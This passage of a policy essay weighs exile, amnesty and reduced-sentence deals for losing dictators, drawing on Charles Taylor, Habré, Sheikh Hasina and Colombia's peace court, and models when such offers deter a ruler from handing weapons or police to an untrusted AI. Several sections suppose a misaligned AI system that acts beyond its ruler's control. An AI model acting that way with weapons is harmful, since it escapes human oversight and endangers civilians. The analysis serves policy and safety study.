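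The third column of the table matters most for desperate AI enlistment. Without an exit, this leader turns to the AI once his chance of winning falls below 15%. If the exile offer reaches him only when his chance is down to 5%, he has already turned to the AI. He would probably still accept the offer, since exile is worth more to him than the AI, but by then the system might control his forces and he might not be able to take that control back. An offer that he refuses when his chance is 60% can therefore be worth making, as long as it stays open and he remembers it when his prospects get worse.

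Denial has to start earlier still, because a careful leader would look for an AI system before he needed one, just as he might move money abroad while still secure. At 30% he wouldn't yet give it control of his army, but he might well buy the chips, copy the model and hire the engineers, and none of that would look desperate.

Neither Assad nor Maduro is likely to have reached the point where an untrusted AI looked attractive. Assad's government probably collapsed too fast. Maduro had months, but if the Post is right, he did not think he needed a long shot. If ABC is right, he understood the danger and distrusted the exit, which would put him much closer to that point. A leader would be more dangerous if he had several months and knew as clearly as Assad did in December that nobody would rescue him. But he would also have time to negotiate a departure, provided that somebody had already found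 a country willing to take him.

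## Keeping the promise after the leader has gone

A leader fulfills his side of an exile deal by leaving, but his host has to keep protecting him until he dies. Charles Taylor is the best-known exile whose host gave him up. He resigned as president of Liberia in August 2003 and flew to Nigeria, which protected him for two years and seven months.

### Charles Taylor in Nigeria

Taylor started Liberia's civil war as a rebel in 1989 and was elected president in 1997. He also backed rebels in neighbouring Sierra Leone who cut off civilians' limbs. In 2002 the UN and Sierra Leone's government set up the Special Court for Sierra Leone to try those most responsible for the crimes of that country's civil war. One of its judges approved a secret indictment of Taylor on 7 March 2003. By June two rebel movements were closing in on Monrovia, his capital, and he travelled to Ghana for peace talks. David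 Crane, the court's American prosecutor, made the indictment public on 4 June, the day the talks opened.

Ghana had promised safety to everyone attending the peace talks, so it ignored Crane's request for an arrest and flew Taylor home on its president's plane. At the opening ceremony, Taylor had offered to leave office if that would bring peace. On 17 June the warring parties signed a ceasefire that kept him out of any transitional government, but it soon collapsed and the rebels shelled Monrovia. Taylor stayed in office for almost eight weeks after the signing, probably hoping for a guarantee against prosecution.

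According to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), the United States, Britain, the UN, the African Union and the West African bloc ECOWAS all pressed Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, to take Taylor in. Obasanjo agreed, on condition that Taylor stayed out of Liberian politics. Taylor left on 11 August, and the warring parties signed a full peace agreement a week later.

The campaign to get Charles Taylor out of Nigeria began the day he arrived, when Human Rights Watch (2003) said the country must not harbour an indicted war criminal. The United States had helped arrange his asylum, but before the end of the year it offered $2 million for his capture. Two Nigerian businessmen, who said Taylor's forces or their allies had cut off their limbs, sued to end his asylum. In 2005 the US Congress and the European Parliament called on Nigeria to hand him over, and the Security Council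 authorised UN peacekeepers to arrest him if he returned to Liberia.

Obasanjo answered that he would give Taylor up only if an elected Liberian government asked. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf became Liberia's elected president in January 2006 and asked in March, reportedly under pressure from the foreign donors her country depended on. International Justice Monitor's *Background* describes what followed. On 25 March Obasanjo told her that Liberia was free to take Taylor into custody, but did not arrest him. Within 48 hours Taylor had disappeared from his villa. Obasanjo was due at the White House on 29 March, and American officials made clear that President Bush would cancel the meeting if Taylor was still missing. Nigerian police caught Taylor that day at the border with Cameroon.

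Taylor testified at his trial that Obasanjo had assured him he could leave the country freely, then lied by calling his departure an escape, MyJoyOnline reported. The court moved the trial to The Hague because of fears that holding it in West Africa would cause unrest. In April 2012 the judges found him guilty on all eleven counts, for planning, aiding and abetting the rebels' crimes, according to the Residual Special Court for Sierra Leone's *Charles Taylor*. They sentenced him, at age 64, to 50 years in prison, and the appeal judges upheld the sentence.

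### What the case taught

Taylor told the court that he would have fought to the end rather than resign if he had known that Nigeria would hand him over. The claim was self-serving, but other rulers could also conclude from his case that exile was unsafe. Gaddafi had seen Taylor go on trial before he refused to leave Libya in 2011. The effect of Taylor's example on other rulers' behaviour is less clear. Krcmaric dates the fall in exile among culpable leaders to 1998, eight years before the handover, so Taylor's fate could have reinforced that fall but not started it.

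The opposite reading is that the case ended Liberia's war and still delivered justice. For *Negotiating peace in Liberia*, Hayner (2007) interviewed the mediator, faction leaders, diplomats and activists who had attended the talks. Nearly all of them, including people who had opposed Crane's timing, thought the indictment had helped. Most delegates had arrived believing Taylor would not give up the presidency, and his removal was the rebels' one non-negotiable demand. The indictment ended his remaining foreign support, showed that the United States had turned against him, and further discouraged soldiers who had gone unpaid for months. Human Rights Watch (2012) and the European Council on Foreign Relations also credit the indictment with helping to make peace possible.

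Hayner did most of her interviewing in Liberia in mid-2006, when the peace had already lasted nearly three years, and she worked for an organisation that promotes justice after atrocities. Some of those present still disagreed about what would have happened if Ghana had arrested Taylor. John Blaney, the American ambassador in Monrovia, believed that hundreds or thousands of people would have died in reprisals, while the chairman of the main rebel group claimed that he would have called off his attack on the capital. Sierra Leone's vice-president later wrote that finding Taylor a way out was already on the agenda of the West African leaders who met that day, so the indictment may have hastened a departure that they were trying to arrange.

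Even if Hayner's witnesses are right, they are praising the indictment, which came before Taylor left. Nigeria broke its promise almost three years later, after the war was over, so handing him over did nothing to end it. The handover did give Sierra Leone's victims a trial, and Hayner reports that many Liberians felt calmer once Taylor could no longer interfere from abroad. But any harm from breaking the promise fell on people in later wars, whose leaders had become harder to persuade. An exile deal made in good faith and an indictment that pushes a leader towards it may work well together once, but the next leader knows that the promise was broken.

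The trial was also expensive. USIP's *The World Becomes a Better Place with Liberia's Taylor Behind Bars* cites an estimate of nearly $250 million, when Sierra Leone was spending about $13 million a year on its entire justice system. The conviction covered only crimes in Sierra Leone, so Liberians never saw Taylor tried for what he had done to them.

### Why hosts give way

By March 2006 Taylor had nothing left to offer Nigeria. His departure had already helped to end a war in which Nigeria had spent money and lost soldiers, and surrendering him was unlikely to restart it. Keeping him meant lawsuits and a quarrel with Washington. The United States could apply pressure easily, since it only had to threaten to cancel a meeting. Taylor later suggested that Obasanjo also wanted a permanent seat on the Security Council for Nigeria and American tolerance of a third term for himself. This was a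 guess, but either would have mattered more to Obasanjo than protecting Taylor.

Obasanjo cared about his reputation and had said he did not want to be seen breaking an agreement with the African Union and ECOWAS. Johnson Sirleaf's request let him comply with Washington while claiming to keep to his own conditions. A host that wants to end an arrangement can usually find a reason like this, often in the terms of exile. By 2005 there were reports that Taylor was meddling in Liberian politics and had backed a coup plot in Ivory Coast. Nobody proved the plot, but only his host could judge whether he had broken the terms.

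Exile protected Hissène Habré for much longer. He ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, when rebels drove him out, and a truth commission later estimated that his government had killed 40,000 people. He fled to Senegal, reportedly with much of Chad's treasury, and used his money to make influential friends. One of his lawyers later became justice minister. Victims persuaded a Senegalese judge to charge him in 2000, but higher courts threw out the case. Belgium then charged him and, when Senegal would not extradite him, sued Senegal at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. In July 2012 the court ruled that Senegal had to prosecute or extradite him without further delay.

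By then Senegalese voters had replaced President Abdoulaye Wade, who had stalled the trial for years, with Macky Sall, who wanted it to go ahead. Police arrested Habré in mid-2013, after he had spent more than 22 years in Senegal. A special court that Senegal had created with the African Union sentenced him to life in prison in 2016, and he died in custody in 2021. Outside pressure took a lot of effort, since his victims spent over a decade on the case and Belgium had to take Senegal to court, and it succeeded when Senegal's government changed.

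Bangladesh, a weaker neighbour, is pressing India to hand over its former prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, who fled to Delhi in August 2024 after mass protests. The UN estimated that up to 1,400 people died in the crackdown on the protests. In November 2025 a tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death in her absence, and Bangladesh then sent what was reportedly its third extradition request (Dawn, *Dhaka again asks India for Hasina’s extradition*, 2025). The Bangladeshi government elected in 2026 has repeated the demand.

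India has neither agreed nor refused to extradite Sheikh Hasina. Officials quoted in Ajker Patrika's *Indian Courts, Not Government, Will Decide Sheikh Hasina Extradition, Say Senior Officials* said the courts would decide. India's 2013 extradition treaty with Bangladesh excludes political offences but does not count murder as one, so the text alone may not protect her. Leaving the matter to the courts gives the government time, and Indian law lets it refuse to surrender her even if they approve extradition.

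Hasina says she wants to go home in December 2026. In mid-November Bangladesh's law minister said that his country had completed its part of the legal process and that the decision was now India's, according to Outlook India's *Sheikh Hasina Extradition* (2026). On 25 November India said that her plan to return was separate from the extradition request, according to bdnews24's *India says Hasina's plan to return to Bangladesh is ‘separate from extradition request’* (2026). If she goes voluntarily, India will be rid of an awkward guest without having extradited her. If she stays, the request will still stand, and India's interest in better relations with Dhaka may grow.

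### How long the promise has to last

A host that probably won't surrender an exiled leader this year may still be unsafe for the rest of the leader's life, because the yearly risks add up. If the risk is 2.5% every year, the chance of twenty safe years is 0.975 to the power of 20, or about 60%. If it is 5%, the chance is about 36%.

Those results can go into the exit inequality from the first section. There, an obedient AI raised the leader's chance of winning to 30%, so he would leave only if the promise was more than 60% reliable. If he wants twenty safe years, a 2.5% yearly risk of the promise being broken only just meets that standard, and a 5% risk falls far short. Without the AI he needed only 10% reliability, so he could have accepted a yearly risk of almost 11%. Access to AI can therefore lead him to reject a host he would otherwise have accepted. But if he thinks the AI is as likely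 to turn on him as to obey, he needs only 30% reliability, and a 5% yearly risk is acceptable again.

The calculation treats a surrender in year nineteen as if it were as bad as one in year one. Some leaders may see it that way, because what they dread is dying in a cell. Others will value each year of freedom for its own sake, and for them the share of the twenty years that they can expect to spend free is a better measure:

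| Yearly risk of surrender | Chance of twenty safe years | Share of twenty years he can expect to be free |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 90% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 77% |
| 5% | 36% | 61% |
| 10% | 12% | 40% |

On the second measure, even a 5% risk just passes the 60% test. A mediator should find out which kind of leader he is dealing with. The leader's age also matters, because someone who leaves at 45 and hopes for thirty safe years needs a yearly risk below about 1.7% to have a 60% chance of getting them.

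Nobody has good figures for the risk that a host will stop protecting an exile, but a rough count is possible. It starts in 1999, just after Pinochet's arrest in London, and covers nine exiles: Idi Amin, Jean-Claude Duvalier, Habré, Taylor, Ben Ali, Jammeh, Assad, Hasina and Mengistu Haile Mariam, the former dictator of Ethiopia, who has lived in Zimbabwe since 1991. They have spent a total of about 85 years abroad since 1999, and two of them lost their host's protection. That is about 2.4% a year, almost exactly the rate at which a leader with an obedient AI would be undecided about accepting exile.

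The average covers hosts with very different records. Both losses came in the 31 or so years that these exiles spent in countries with competitive elections (France, Senegal, Nigeria and India), which makes the risk there over 6% a year. There were none in about 53 years in Saudi Arabia, Zimbabwe, Equatorial Guinea and Russia. These are famous cases rather than a proper sample, and two events are too few to establish a rate. Even if the risk were 5% a year, 53 years would pass without a loss about one time in fifteen. But the pattern fits the earlier evidence that dictators prefer to flee to other dictatorships.

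### A host that can resist pressure

The simplest way to lower the yearly risk is to choose a host that outsiders can't easily pressure, such as Russia or Equatorial Guinea. The promise may still not outlast the ruler who made it, but Mengistu's case is mildly reassuring. Robert Mugabe gave him refuge, and an Ethiopian court sentenced him to death in his absence in 2008. After soldiers removed Mugabe in 2017, the next president did not send Mengistu back.

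A change of ruler in the host country is probably most dangerous for an exile when the new ruler wants something from the exile's enemies, as Sall wanted to show that Senegal respected the law. Powerful hosts will also give up an exile if offered enough. Syria may become able to offer Russia more for Assad, and he has no means of matching it.

### Several guarantors

Having many guarantors did not protect Taylor. Two regional organisations, the UN and two Western powers backed the promise made to him, but guarantors who only endorse a promise lose nothing when somebody else breaks it. By 2006 several of them were pursuing him.

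A group of guarantors would help if the host needed the consent of all of them to surrender the exile. Suppose three governments each had a 10% chance of consenting in a given year. If they decided independently, the chance that all three would consent that year would be 0.1%. But governments that respond to the same American or European pressure do not decide independently, and if the three always moved together, the risk would be 10% again. The guarantors should therefore have different patrons and interests. The joint declaration on Jammeh's departure had three sponsors, but it gave none of them a veto over what Equatorial Guinea does with him.

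A host country could make its guarantee more credible by depositing a large sum with a third party, which it would lose if it surrendered the exiled leader for a reason the deal did not allow. No deal described here included such a deposit, and a court might refuse to enforce a contract that shields an indicted person from arrest.

### A Security Council deferral

The twelve-month suspension that might have helped Kony comes from Article 16 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC. Most promises of exile last until somebody breaks them, but this suspension ends after a year unless at least nine of the fifteen Security Council members vote to renew it and no permanent member vetoes it. Twenty years of safety would take nineteen consecutive renewals. If each had a 95% chance of passing, the chance of getting all nineteen would be about 38%.

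The real chance is probably lower, because the Council has never granted a deferral to a leader. In 2002 and 2003 it used Article 16 to exempt peacekeepers from states outside the court, because the United States insisted. The United States gave up on a third year when it couldn't get the votes. The African Union asked for a deferral for Omar al-Bashir of Sudan without success. In 2013 a resolution to defer the cases against Kenya's president and his deputy failed with only seven votes.

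The ICC's prosecutor can also decide under Article 53 that a case would not serve "the interests of justice". In *When Should the ICC Prosecutor Defer Investigations or Prosecutions*, de Souza Dias and Akande argue that peace talks should count towards such a decision, especially if they include some form of justice for victims. The prosecutor's office rejected that reading in its policy papers of 2007 and 2013. Even if the policy changed, judges would have to review the decision, and the prosecutor could reopen the matter at any time based on new facts. De Souza Dias and Akande see this as an advantage because it keeps justice possible. A decision that can be reopened may be enough for a mediator who needs six quiet months, but it offers little to a leader who wants protection for the rest of his life.

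Neither device would have saved Taylor, whose indictment came from a different court.

### Immunity written into law

Three days before Taylor left, his government tried to pass an amnesty law in Monrovia without telling the negotiators in Ghana. Hayner treats this as an act of bad faith. The law would not have helped Taylor much, because a national amnesty generally doesn't bind an international court. The Special Court had to decide that question about Sierra Leone's own 1999 peace deal, which gave a complete pardon to the rebel leader Foday Sankoh and his fighters. The UN's envoy had stated in a last-minute note to the deal that the pardon did not cover international crimes. In 2004 the court's appeal judges ruled that the pardon could not stop the court from trying such crimes. The same year they rejected Taylor's claim that he was immune because he had been a head of state when the court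 charged him.

Immunity laws protect a leader better at home than abroad, as long as he stays in the country and later parliaments don't change the law. Yemen's parliament granted Ali Abdullah Saleh full immunity in January 2012 in return for his resignation. No Yemeni court tried him, but the promise still served both him and his country badly. He kept his money and the loyalty of many army units, joined forces with the Houthi rebels he had once fought, and helped them take the capital in 2014. They killed him in 2017 after he broke with them.

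### A constitution that outlives the regime

An outgoing regime can protect itself more thoroughly by writing the rules its successors must govern under. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) studied 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. They recorded whether each new democracy began under a constitution written by the dictatorship, and whether the last ruler before democracy went into exile, went to prison or died violently within a year of losing office. It makes sense to count exile as a punishment here, because the question is whether the ruler could stay safely at home.

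In 54 of the transitions, the new democracy inherited the dictatorship's constitution. Five of those rulers (9%) suffered one of these fates, though none died. Of the 59 rulers whose successors used another constitution, 14 (24%) suffered one of them. Using a simple statistical model, Albertus and Menaldo estimated the reduction in risk at about 15 percentage points, or 19 after allowing for wars and international crises.

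Albertus and Menaldo explain that such constitutions can give the old elite extra seats, let the army choose its own commanders, and make new laws hard to pass. Chile's 1980 constitution, written by General Pinochet's regime, did all three. New governments tend to keep such rules because it is hard to assemble a coalition big enough to change them, because the army can use the rules to judge when to object, and because a government that ignores one part of the constitution weakens its claim to the rest. This solves the commitment problem better than a promise does, since the people who would have to break the arrangement lack the power to.

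One objection is that dictators strong enough to impose a constitution would be safe without one. To address this, Albertus and Menaldo used two features that should affect a ruler's fate only by making it easier to impose a constitution: how long the country had had an organised state, and whether its legislature had real power over the executive before democracy. The result held. They add that some powerful rulers without such a constitution, such as Marcos, were punished, while some weak rulers who had one, such as B. J. Habibie of Indonesia, were not. Still, an old state with a working legislature may also have careful courts and a disciplined army, which could protect a former ruler whatever the constitution contained. Their statistical checks might not detect this if both features had the same flaw.

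The one-year limit is a bigger problem for anyone promising a safe old age. Three rulers whom the study counts as safe under an inherited constitution were later arrested or sentenced. Pinochet left the presidency in 1990, and British police arrested him eight years later. Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea stepped down in 1988 and was jailed in December 1995. Later that month, parliament passed a special law to allow his prosecution. He was sentenced to death, but a later president pardoned him. Turkey's constitution gave Kenan Evren immunity until voters removed the clause in 2010, and a court sentenced him to life in prison in 2014, when he was 96. Albertus and Menaldo find that rulers lived longer after leaving office where the constitution survived, but a long life doesn't show that a ruler escaped prison, since Chun lived to 90.

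Evren's immunity lasted 28 years, longer than most exiles can expect to be protected. But for this kind of protection a leader has to get a constitution adopted, and the study's results suggest that this takes a functioning state and legislature. A ruler whose army is deserting and whose enemies are outside the capital has neither. He would have had to start while he still expected to win, when, by the earlier calculation, he had little reason to leave.

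If a leader does start early, the army's privileges are the part of the bargain that could cause trouble with AI. Chile's generals kept the right to choose their own commander. A similar clause today could leave officers loyal to the old regime in charge of the country's military AI systems, with no elected official entitled to inspect them.

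## Offering an exit without rewarding threats

The more dependable a promise of exile is, the more a ruler might do to get one. Suppose a president who has massacred civilians is losing a war and has no AI. Other governments can safely leave him to his enemies or to a court. A second president with the same record connects his missile forces to a system that nobody fully controls, and makes it known that he will let it act freely if he falls. Other governments give him a villa, bodyguards and a promise of immunity. Other rulers would notice and start acquiring such systems.

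This bargain harms people who have no part in making it. The families of the dead lose their trial, while much of the benefit goes to people in other countries who are now safer from the AI. The next ruler may also kill more readily if he expects to retire in comfort, so an offer meant to prevent one catastrophe could cause several. Protecting people from the results of bad conduct makes that conduct more likely, which economists call moral hazard.

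The objection that exits reward threats applies to some leaders more than others. A leader who would turn to an untrusted AI out of desperation isn't threatening anybody, and an exit removes his reason to do it. But a mediator will struggle to tell him apart from a blackmailer, since both have reason to sound desperate.

### Where the harm would come from

The prospect of an exit offer could weaken the deterrence of crimes that rulers commit long before they need one, whether or not AI is involved. Krcmaric found that mass killings dropped after 1998. If even part of that drop comes from rulers' fear of having nowhere to retire, making exile safe again for everyone would lead to more deaths. The harm depends on what rulers expect when they decide whether to kill, so a well-publicised general offer would do more damage than a quiet offer to one ruler.

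The offer could also give rulers a reason to build a threat. Exile creates less of an incentive than a ransom would, because anyone can use money but only a ruler who expects to lose office wants exile. A secure ruler might still acquire a dangerous system as insurance. And if he sees another ruler's threat succeed, he might make one himself to get aid or an end to sanctions.

The last danger is that concessions encourage a blackmailer to demand more. Méndez and Kelley give two examples in *Peace making, justice and the ICC*. During the Juba talks, donors delivered aid directly to the leaders of the Lord's Resistance Army to keep them negotiating. Méndez and Kelley think this emboldened the rebels to defy the ICC's warrants and demand further concessions. In Darfur, Sudan's government repeatedly blocked relief organisations in retaliation for peacekeeping and prosecutions, and other governments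 gave way several times. Nobody has measured how much the concessions contributed to this behaviour in either case.

Both the rebels and the Sudanese government kept their forces after they were paid. A ruler who goes into exile gives up most of his forces, so repeat demands should be less of a problem. But if he has kept a way to restart the AI from abroad, he can ask for a bigger allowance every year. Outsiders should therefore hold back most of what they have promised until he has handed over the passwords and hardware.

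### How many extra threats would cancel the benefit

Suppose that three of ten desperate leaders would enlist an untrusted AI if they had no exit, and that an offer of exile dissuades two of the three. The offer also provokes extra threats from leaders who hope to extract an offer, and each extra threat has a 10% chance of being carried out. The offer then prevents two releases of an AI system and causes, on average, one release for every ten extra threats, so it does net harm only if it provokes more than 20.

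Twenty is twice the number of desperate leaders in the example. If each of the ten made one extra threat, the offer would cause one release on average and still prevent two. With these figures, the offer does net harm only if many of the threats come from rulers who weren't desperate or the same people make them repeatedly.

Nobody knows any of these numbers. The ten only sets the scale. The three is a guess, because no such enlistment is on record, and the two is a guess about how many of those imaginary leaders would accept exile. There is no history of AI blackmail from which to estimate the 10%. The number of extra threats, on which the whole answer depends, is the hardest to estimate, and small changes in the other figures move the limit a long way:

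| Leaders the offer dissuades | Chance that a threat is carried out | Extra threats that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | 20 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 40% | 5 |
| 1 | 25% | 4 |

The 10% figure could be too low for AI. A ruler who threatens to use an ordinary weapon can back down at the last moment. To make an AI threat believable, he may have to connect the system to something dangerous, and a misaligned system might then act before he decides. But many threats would be empty because the ruler had no such system.

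The calculation also treats a desperate leader enlisting an AI and a leader carrying out a threat as equally bad. If half of all enlistments are harmless, because the AI obeys or is too weak to matter, but every carried-out threat is a disaster, the limit falls from 20 threats to 10. Any extra massacres by rulers who never use AI should also count against offering exits.

### Refusing on principle

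Some people would reject the bargain even if its expected benefits outweighed its harms. Juan Méndez, a former UN special adviser on preventing genocide, and his co-author Jeremy Kelley argue that justice "cannot be subject to bargaining". They want peace talks, the protection of civilians, relief work and prosecution to proceed together, with no party allowed to make its consent to one depend on concessions in another. If rulers believed that nobody would ever agree to drop a trial, they would have no reason to threaten catastrophe to avoid one.

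Méndez and Kelley's main case is Ahmed Harun, a Sudanese minister whom the ICC wanted over Darfur. For three years after the court issued his warrant in 2007, mediators ignored it while they pursued talks, peacekeeping and aid. Harun, who held the humanitarian affairs post, obstructed the aid and the peacekeepers. In 2011 the UN flew him to a disputed border region to mediate. Méndez and Kelley conclude that putting peace ahead of justice achieved neither.

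In this case, ignoring the warrant did not bring peace. It is unclear whether enforcing it would have worked, because Sudan's government was threatening to expel the peacekeepers and aid workers. Méndez and Kelley also cite the Goma agreement of January 2008 between Congo's government and its armed groups, which ruled out amnesty for the crimes the ICC tries. The next month, Congo arrested a former militia leader and sent him to The Hague, and the disarmament continued. But heavy fighting returned to the region later that year. Méndez and Kelley concede that there may be no empirical proof that prosecutions prevent new crimes.

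Bantekas argues in *Peace, Justice or Both?* that indictments have never blocked a settlement and that international courts have never brought about a viable peace by holding back from prosecution. The first claim is hard to reconcile with reports that Joseph Kony abandoned the Juba peace talks over the International Criminal Court's warrant for his arrest. The second rests on few cases, because international courts seldom hold back.

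The moral argument against exit deals doesn't depend on this evidence. It holds that a trial belongs to the victims, so a mediator has no right to give it away. That is a serious reason to refuse an ordinary deal, but it is less decisive when refusal could expose millions of people to an uncontrolled AI. Those people have claims too, and may have had nothing to do with the war. Refusal also deters rulers only if they believe it, and they have reason to doubt it because Charles Taylor got asylum after he was indicted.

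### What the law allows

Bantekas notes that international law doesn't prohibit negotiating with a suspected war criminal, but states have a clear duty to prosecute international crimes. The Genocide Convention requires them to punish genocide, and the UN torture convention requires them to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers. The Geneva Conventions impose a similar duty for the gravest crimes in wars between states.

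None of these treaties mentions amnesties. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, governments should try to grant the broadest possible amnesty after a civil war, although the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets this as excluding war crimes. An amnesty for rebellion is therefore lawful, but an amnesty for genocide or torture almost certainly breaks a state's obligations. Lawyers still disagree about amnesties for some other atrocities, partly because there is no general treaty on crimes against humanity, but courts have become less willing to accept them. In 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that El Salvador's amnesty could not block an investigation of the 1981 El Mozote massacre.

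A national amnesty may also fail to prevent prosecution in an international court, as Sierra Leone's rebels found. The ICC can step in when a state is unwilling or unable to prosecute genuinely, so a leader has to consider whether the court would accept a lenient deal as genuine.

In *'Accountability Is Deferred Rather Than Delivered'*, the conflict-resolution scholar Johannes Langer tells Baradhan that he thinks blanket amnesties for those most responsible are very hard to defend under the ICC's treaty. But he says states can use punishments other than prison if judges supervise the punishments, victims take part, the truth comes out and the guilty lose their political or military power. He calls this "accountable leniency", as opposed to "disguised impunity".

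### Colombia's middle course

Colombia has tried accountable leniency on a large scale. Its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC rebels provided for a special court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, which began work in 2018 and tries soldiers as well as guerrillas. People who make an early and full confession to serious crimes serve five to eight years of restricted liberty outside prison, doing work that benefits victims. Those who confess late can spend the same period in prison, and those who deny everything and are convicted can get up to 20 years.

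On 1 July 2026 the court's appeal judges upheld its first sentences against the FARC's leadership. Seven former commanders, whom the court held responsible for kidnapping 21,396 people, received eight years each, according to Las2orillas' *El veterano magistrado Eduardo Cifuentes leyó la sentencia definitiva* (2026). They must work from eight to five on weekdays at tasks such as clearing mines and searching for missing people, and live in the municipality the court assigns. If they don't comply, they can go to prison.

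The original judgment was too vague, according to Bermúdez Liévano (2026) in *Colombia*. The appeal judges revoked 36 of its orders, added 35 proposals from victims and set fixed schedules (KienyKe, *Más de 21.000 secuestros*). They also upheld sanctions on 12 former soldiers in the cases of 135 victims whom the army had falsely presented as combat deaths (ABC Color, *Colombia ratifica condenas a exjefes de FARC y exmilitares*, 2026).

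More than 13,000 FARC fighters gave up their weapons, and about 11,000 still keep to the agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *Ten years after Colombia’s peace deal, violence is rising again* (2026). The reward for confessing also seems to work. Carolina Corcho, a senator who defends the court, says in Infobae's *En el Congreso comenzó el debate para eliminar la JEP* (2026) that 245 of the 336 people the court considers most responsible have admitted the facts.

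But the court has been slow, issuing its first sentence in September 2025, almost nine years after the agreement. Supporters of a bill to close it early count four sentences by May 2026, at a cost of more than 4 trillion pesos (roughly a billion US dollars), according to Infobae's *La JEP no podría extenderse más allá de 2028* (2026).

Colombia's murder rate in 2017 was its lowest in more than three decades, but other armed groups have since expanded. The armed forces estimate that these groups have about 29,000 members, up from 13,000 in 2022, according to MercoPress' *El acuerdo de paz de Colombia cumple diez años* (2026). In October 2026 the new government told the Security Council that 132,000 people had been killed since the peace agreement. Nobody could independently verify that figure, according to Lederer's *Colombia's new government* (2026), and it doesn't show how many people would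 have died without the agreement.

Critics blame the growth of these groups on impunity. Leniency may have contributed, but the state also failed to take over the territory the FARC left. The area planted with coca rose from 146,000 hectares in 2016 to 261,000 in 2024. By November 2025, Colombia had fully carried out only 36% of the agreement's 578 provisions, according to Infobae's *The Economist lanzó duras críticas a la implementación del Acuerdo de Paz* (2026).

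Colombia also tried leniency without conditions. President Gustavo Petro's government, which took office in 2022, suspended arrest warrants for more than 200 members of armed groups to keep them in talks. It did not require them to tell the truth or answer to victims, and no judge oversaw the suspensions. Langer says many went back to crime and the state has lost track of them. The comparison favours conditions, but it is imperfect because the FARC had agreed to disarm and the other groups had not. Langer also blames unenforced ceasefires.

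A leader weighing such a deal would notice how its beneficiaries have fared. Gestión's *Colombia aún lucha por reconciliarse y frenar la violencia* (2026) reports a UN count of 501 former fighters murdered. That is nearly 4% of those who disarmed. The legal promise is also at risk. President Abelardo de la Espriella, in office since August 2026, has cut the court's budget. His allies' bill to close the court in March 2028 failed on 18 November, when opposition senators left the chamber without a quorum, but its sponsor plans to bring it back in 2027, according to El Espectador's *Se hundió en Senado el proyecto para limitar la JEP en 2028*.

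The possibility of ICC involvement gives Colombia some reason to keep its special peace court, the JEP. The ICC prosecutor closed the preliminary examination of Colombia in 2021 after the state promised to support the new system. The JEP has warned that weakening it could bring the ICC back, as Infobae's *La JEP cuestionó el proyecto que busca acabar con el tribunal* (2026) reports. The ICC's return would also worry the army, since about a third of the people before the JEP come from the security forces.

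Langer thinks the Colombian model works because the FARC gave up its weapons as part of the deal, and that cases stall where the accused still control the state. The model could suit a ruler who is ready to step down and could live safely at home. A ruler whose successors would kill him needs a country willing to supervise his sentence abroad.

### Conditions that make a threat worthless

Outsiders could offer every departing leader the same terms, whether or not he has threatened anyone. Threats would then gain him nothing, as long as outsiders refused to improve the terms under pressure. But this would weaken deterrence more than a selective offer would, because it would also cover murderous rulers who would have fallen anyway.

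An offer to everyone becomes dangerous if it stays open after a leader has used the AI. In the earlier example, a losing leader chose exile, worth 20 to him, over an untrusted AI with a 15% chance of keeping him in power, which was worth 100. If he is sure that he could still go into exile after the AI failed, the gamble is worth 15 plus 85% of 20, or 32. Even if he has only a one-in-three chance of getting out, it is worth almost 21. In either case, he would try the AI first and go into exile only if it failed.

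The offer should end once the leader gives the AI wide power. The deal has to define that point precisely, for example as the moment he lets a system direct weapons or police without human approval. Someone independent must judge whether he has done so, or his successors could accuse him falsely to escape their promise.

This rule deters leaders who haven't yet turned to the AI, but once a leader has done so, it leaves him no reason to stop. He may be the only person with the passwords, so getting his help could matter far more than punishing him.

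A narrower deal would protect the leader for past crimes but not for enlisting the AI. This keeps a penalty for the act that outsiders most want to prevent, but if he has already committed it, a long sentence for that alone would make the rest of his protection nearly worthless. Handing power to an AI system isn't an international crime in itself, and if the system killed civilians against his wishes, the ICC would probably struggle to prove the intent its treaty requires. The deal would therefore have to name the act and the court that would try it. Its amnesty for past atrocities is the part least likely to survive a legal challenge.

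Reduced sentences are easier to defend in court than immunity, and they can be at least as attractive. Suppose a leader values eight years of restricted liberty, followed by freedom, at 30, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the courts will honour the arrangement. Its expected value to him is 21, slightly more than the 20 he would expect from an exile he values at 50 but considers only 40% reliable.

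A leader who has already enlisted the AI could also earn a shorter sentence by handing over every password and copy of the system and helping engineers shut it down. International tribunals offer a loose precedent, since, as Bantekas notes, they have reduced sentences for people who bring evidence of other atrocities.

The late terms must be clearly worse than the early ones. If the leader expects an even chance of getting out alive after the AI fails, any late deal he values above about 12 makes enlisting the AI look better than leaving now. Surrender to The Hague, worth 15 to him in the earlier example, is already above that limit, and no government should turn away a leader who wants to surrender. The better remedy is to make the early offer more believable. If he thought exile 45% reliable instead of 40%, it would be worth 22.5 to him, while gambling on the AI, with The Hague to fall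 back on, would be worth only about 21.

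## Offering amnesty to officials and soldiers

A leader who rejects every offer still needs other people to deploy an untrusted AI system. Some must buy the chips, install the system and connect it to weapons or police records, while thousands of soldiers and officials keep the regime running. Outsiders can make these people a separate offer, usually amnesty in return for refusing to help or changing sides.

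Most officials and soldiers should be easier to persuade than the leader. They have less to answer for, so courts are less likely to overturn an amnesty for a radar officer or a network engineer. A colonel could also keep his rank, pension and house under the next government, while the leader loses the presidency whatever happens. That government will need experienced soldiers, engineers and tax officials, so it has a reason to keep its word to them that it doesn't have with a retired dictator. The security chiefs closest to the leader are harder to persuade, because many of them have ordered killings and made their fortunes through him.

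### Why nobody wants to go first

An officer who is thinking of leaving has to guess whether the regime will fall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a defector gets 60 if it falls and 0 if it survives and catches him. A loyalist gets 70 if it survives and 10 if it falls. The officer defects when

60 × (chance of collapse) > 70 × (chance of survival) + 10 × (chance of collapse)

which means once he thinks collapse more than about 58% likely. Without an amnesty, the new government might jail him as well, so being on the winning side is worth only 20, and collapse has to look about 88% likely before he moves. Other offers give other thresholds:

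| What outsiders offer | How likely collapse must look before he defects |
|---|---|
| No amnesty | 88% |
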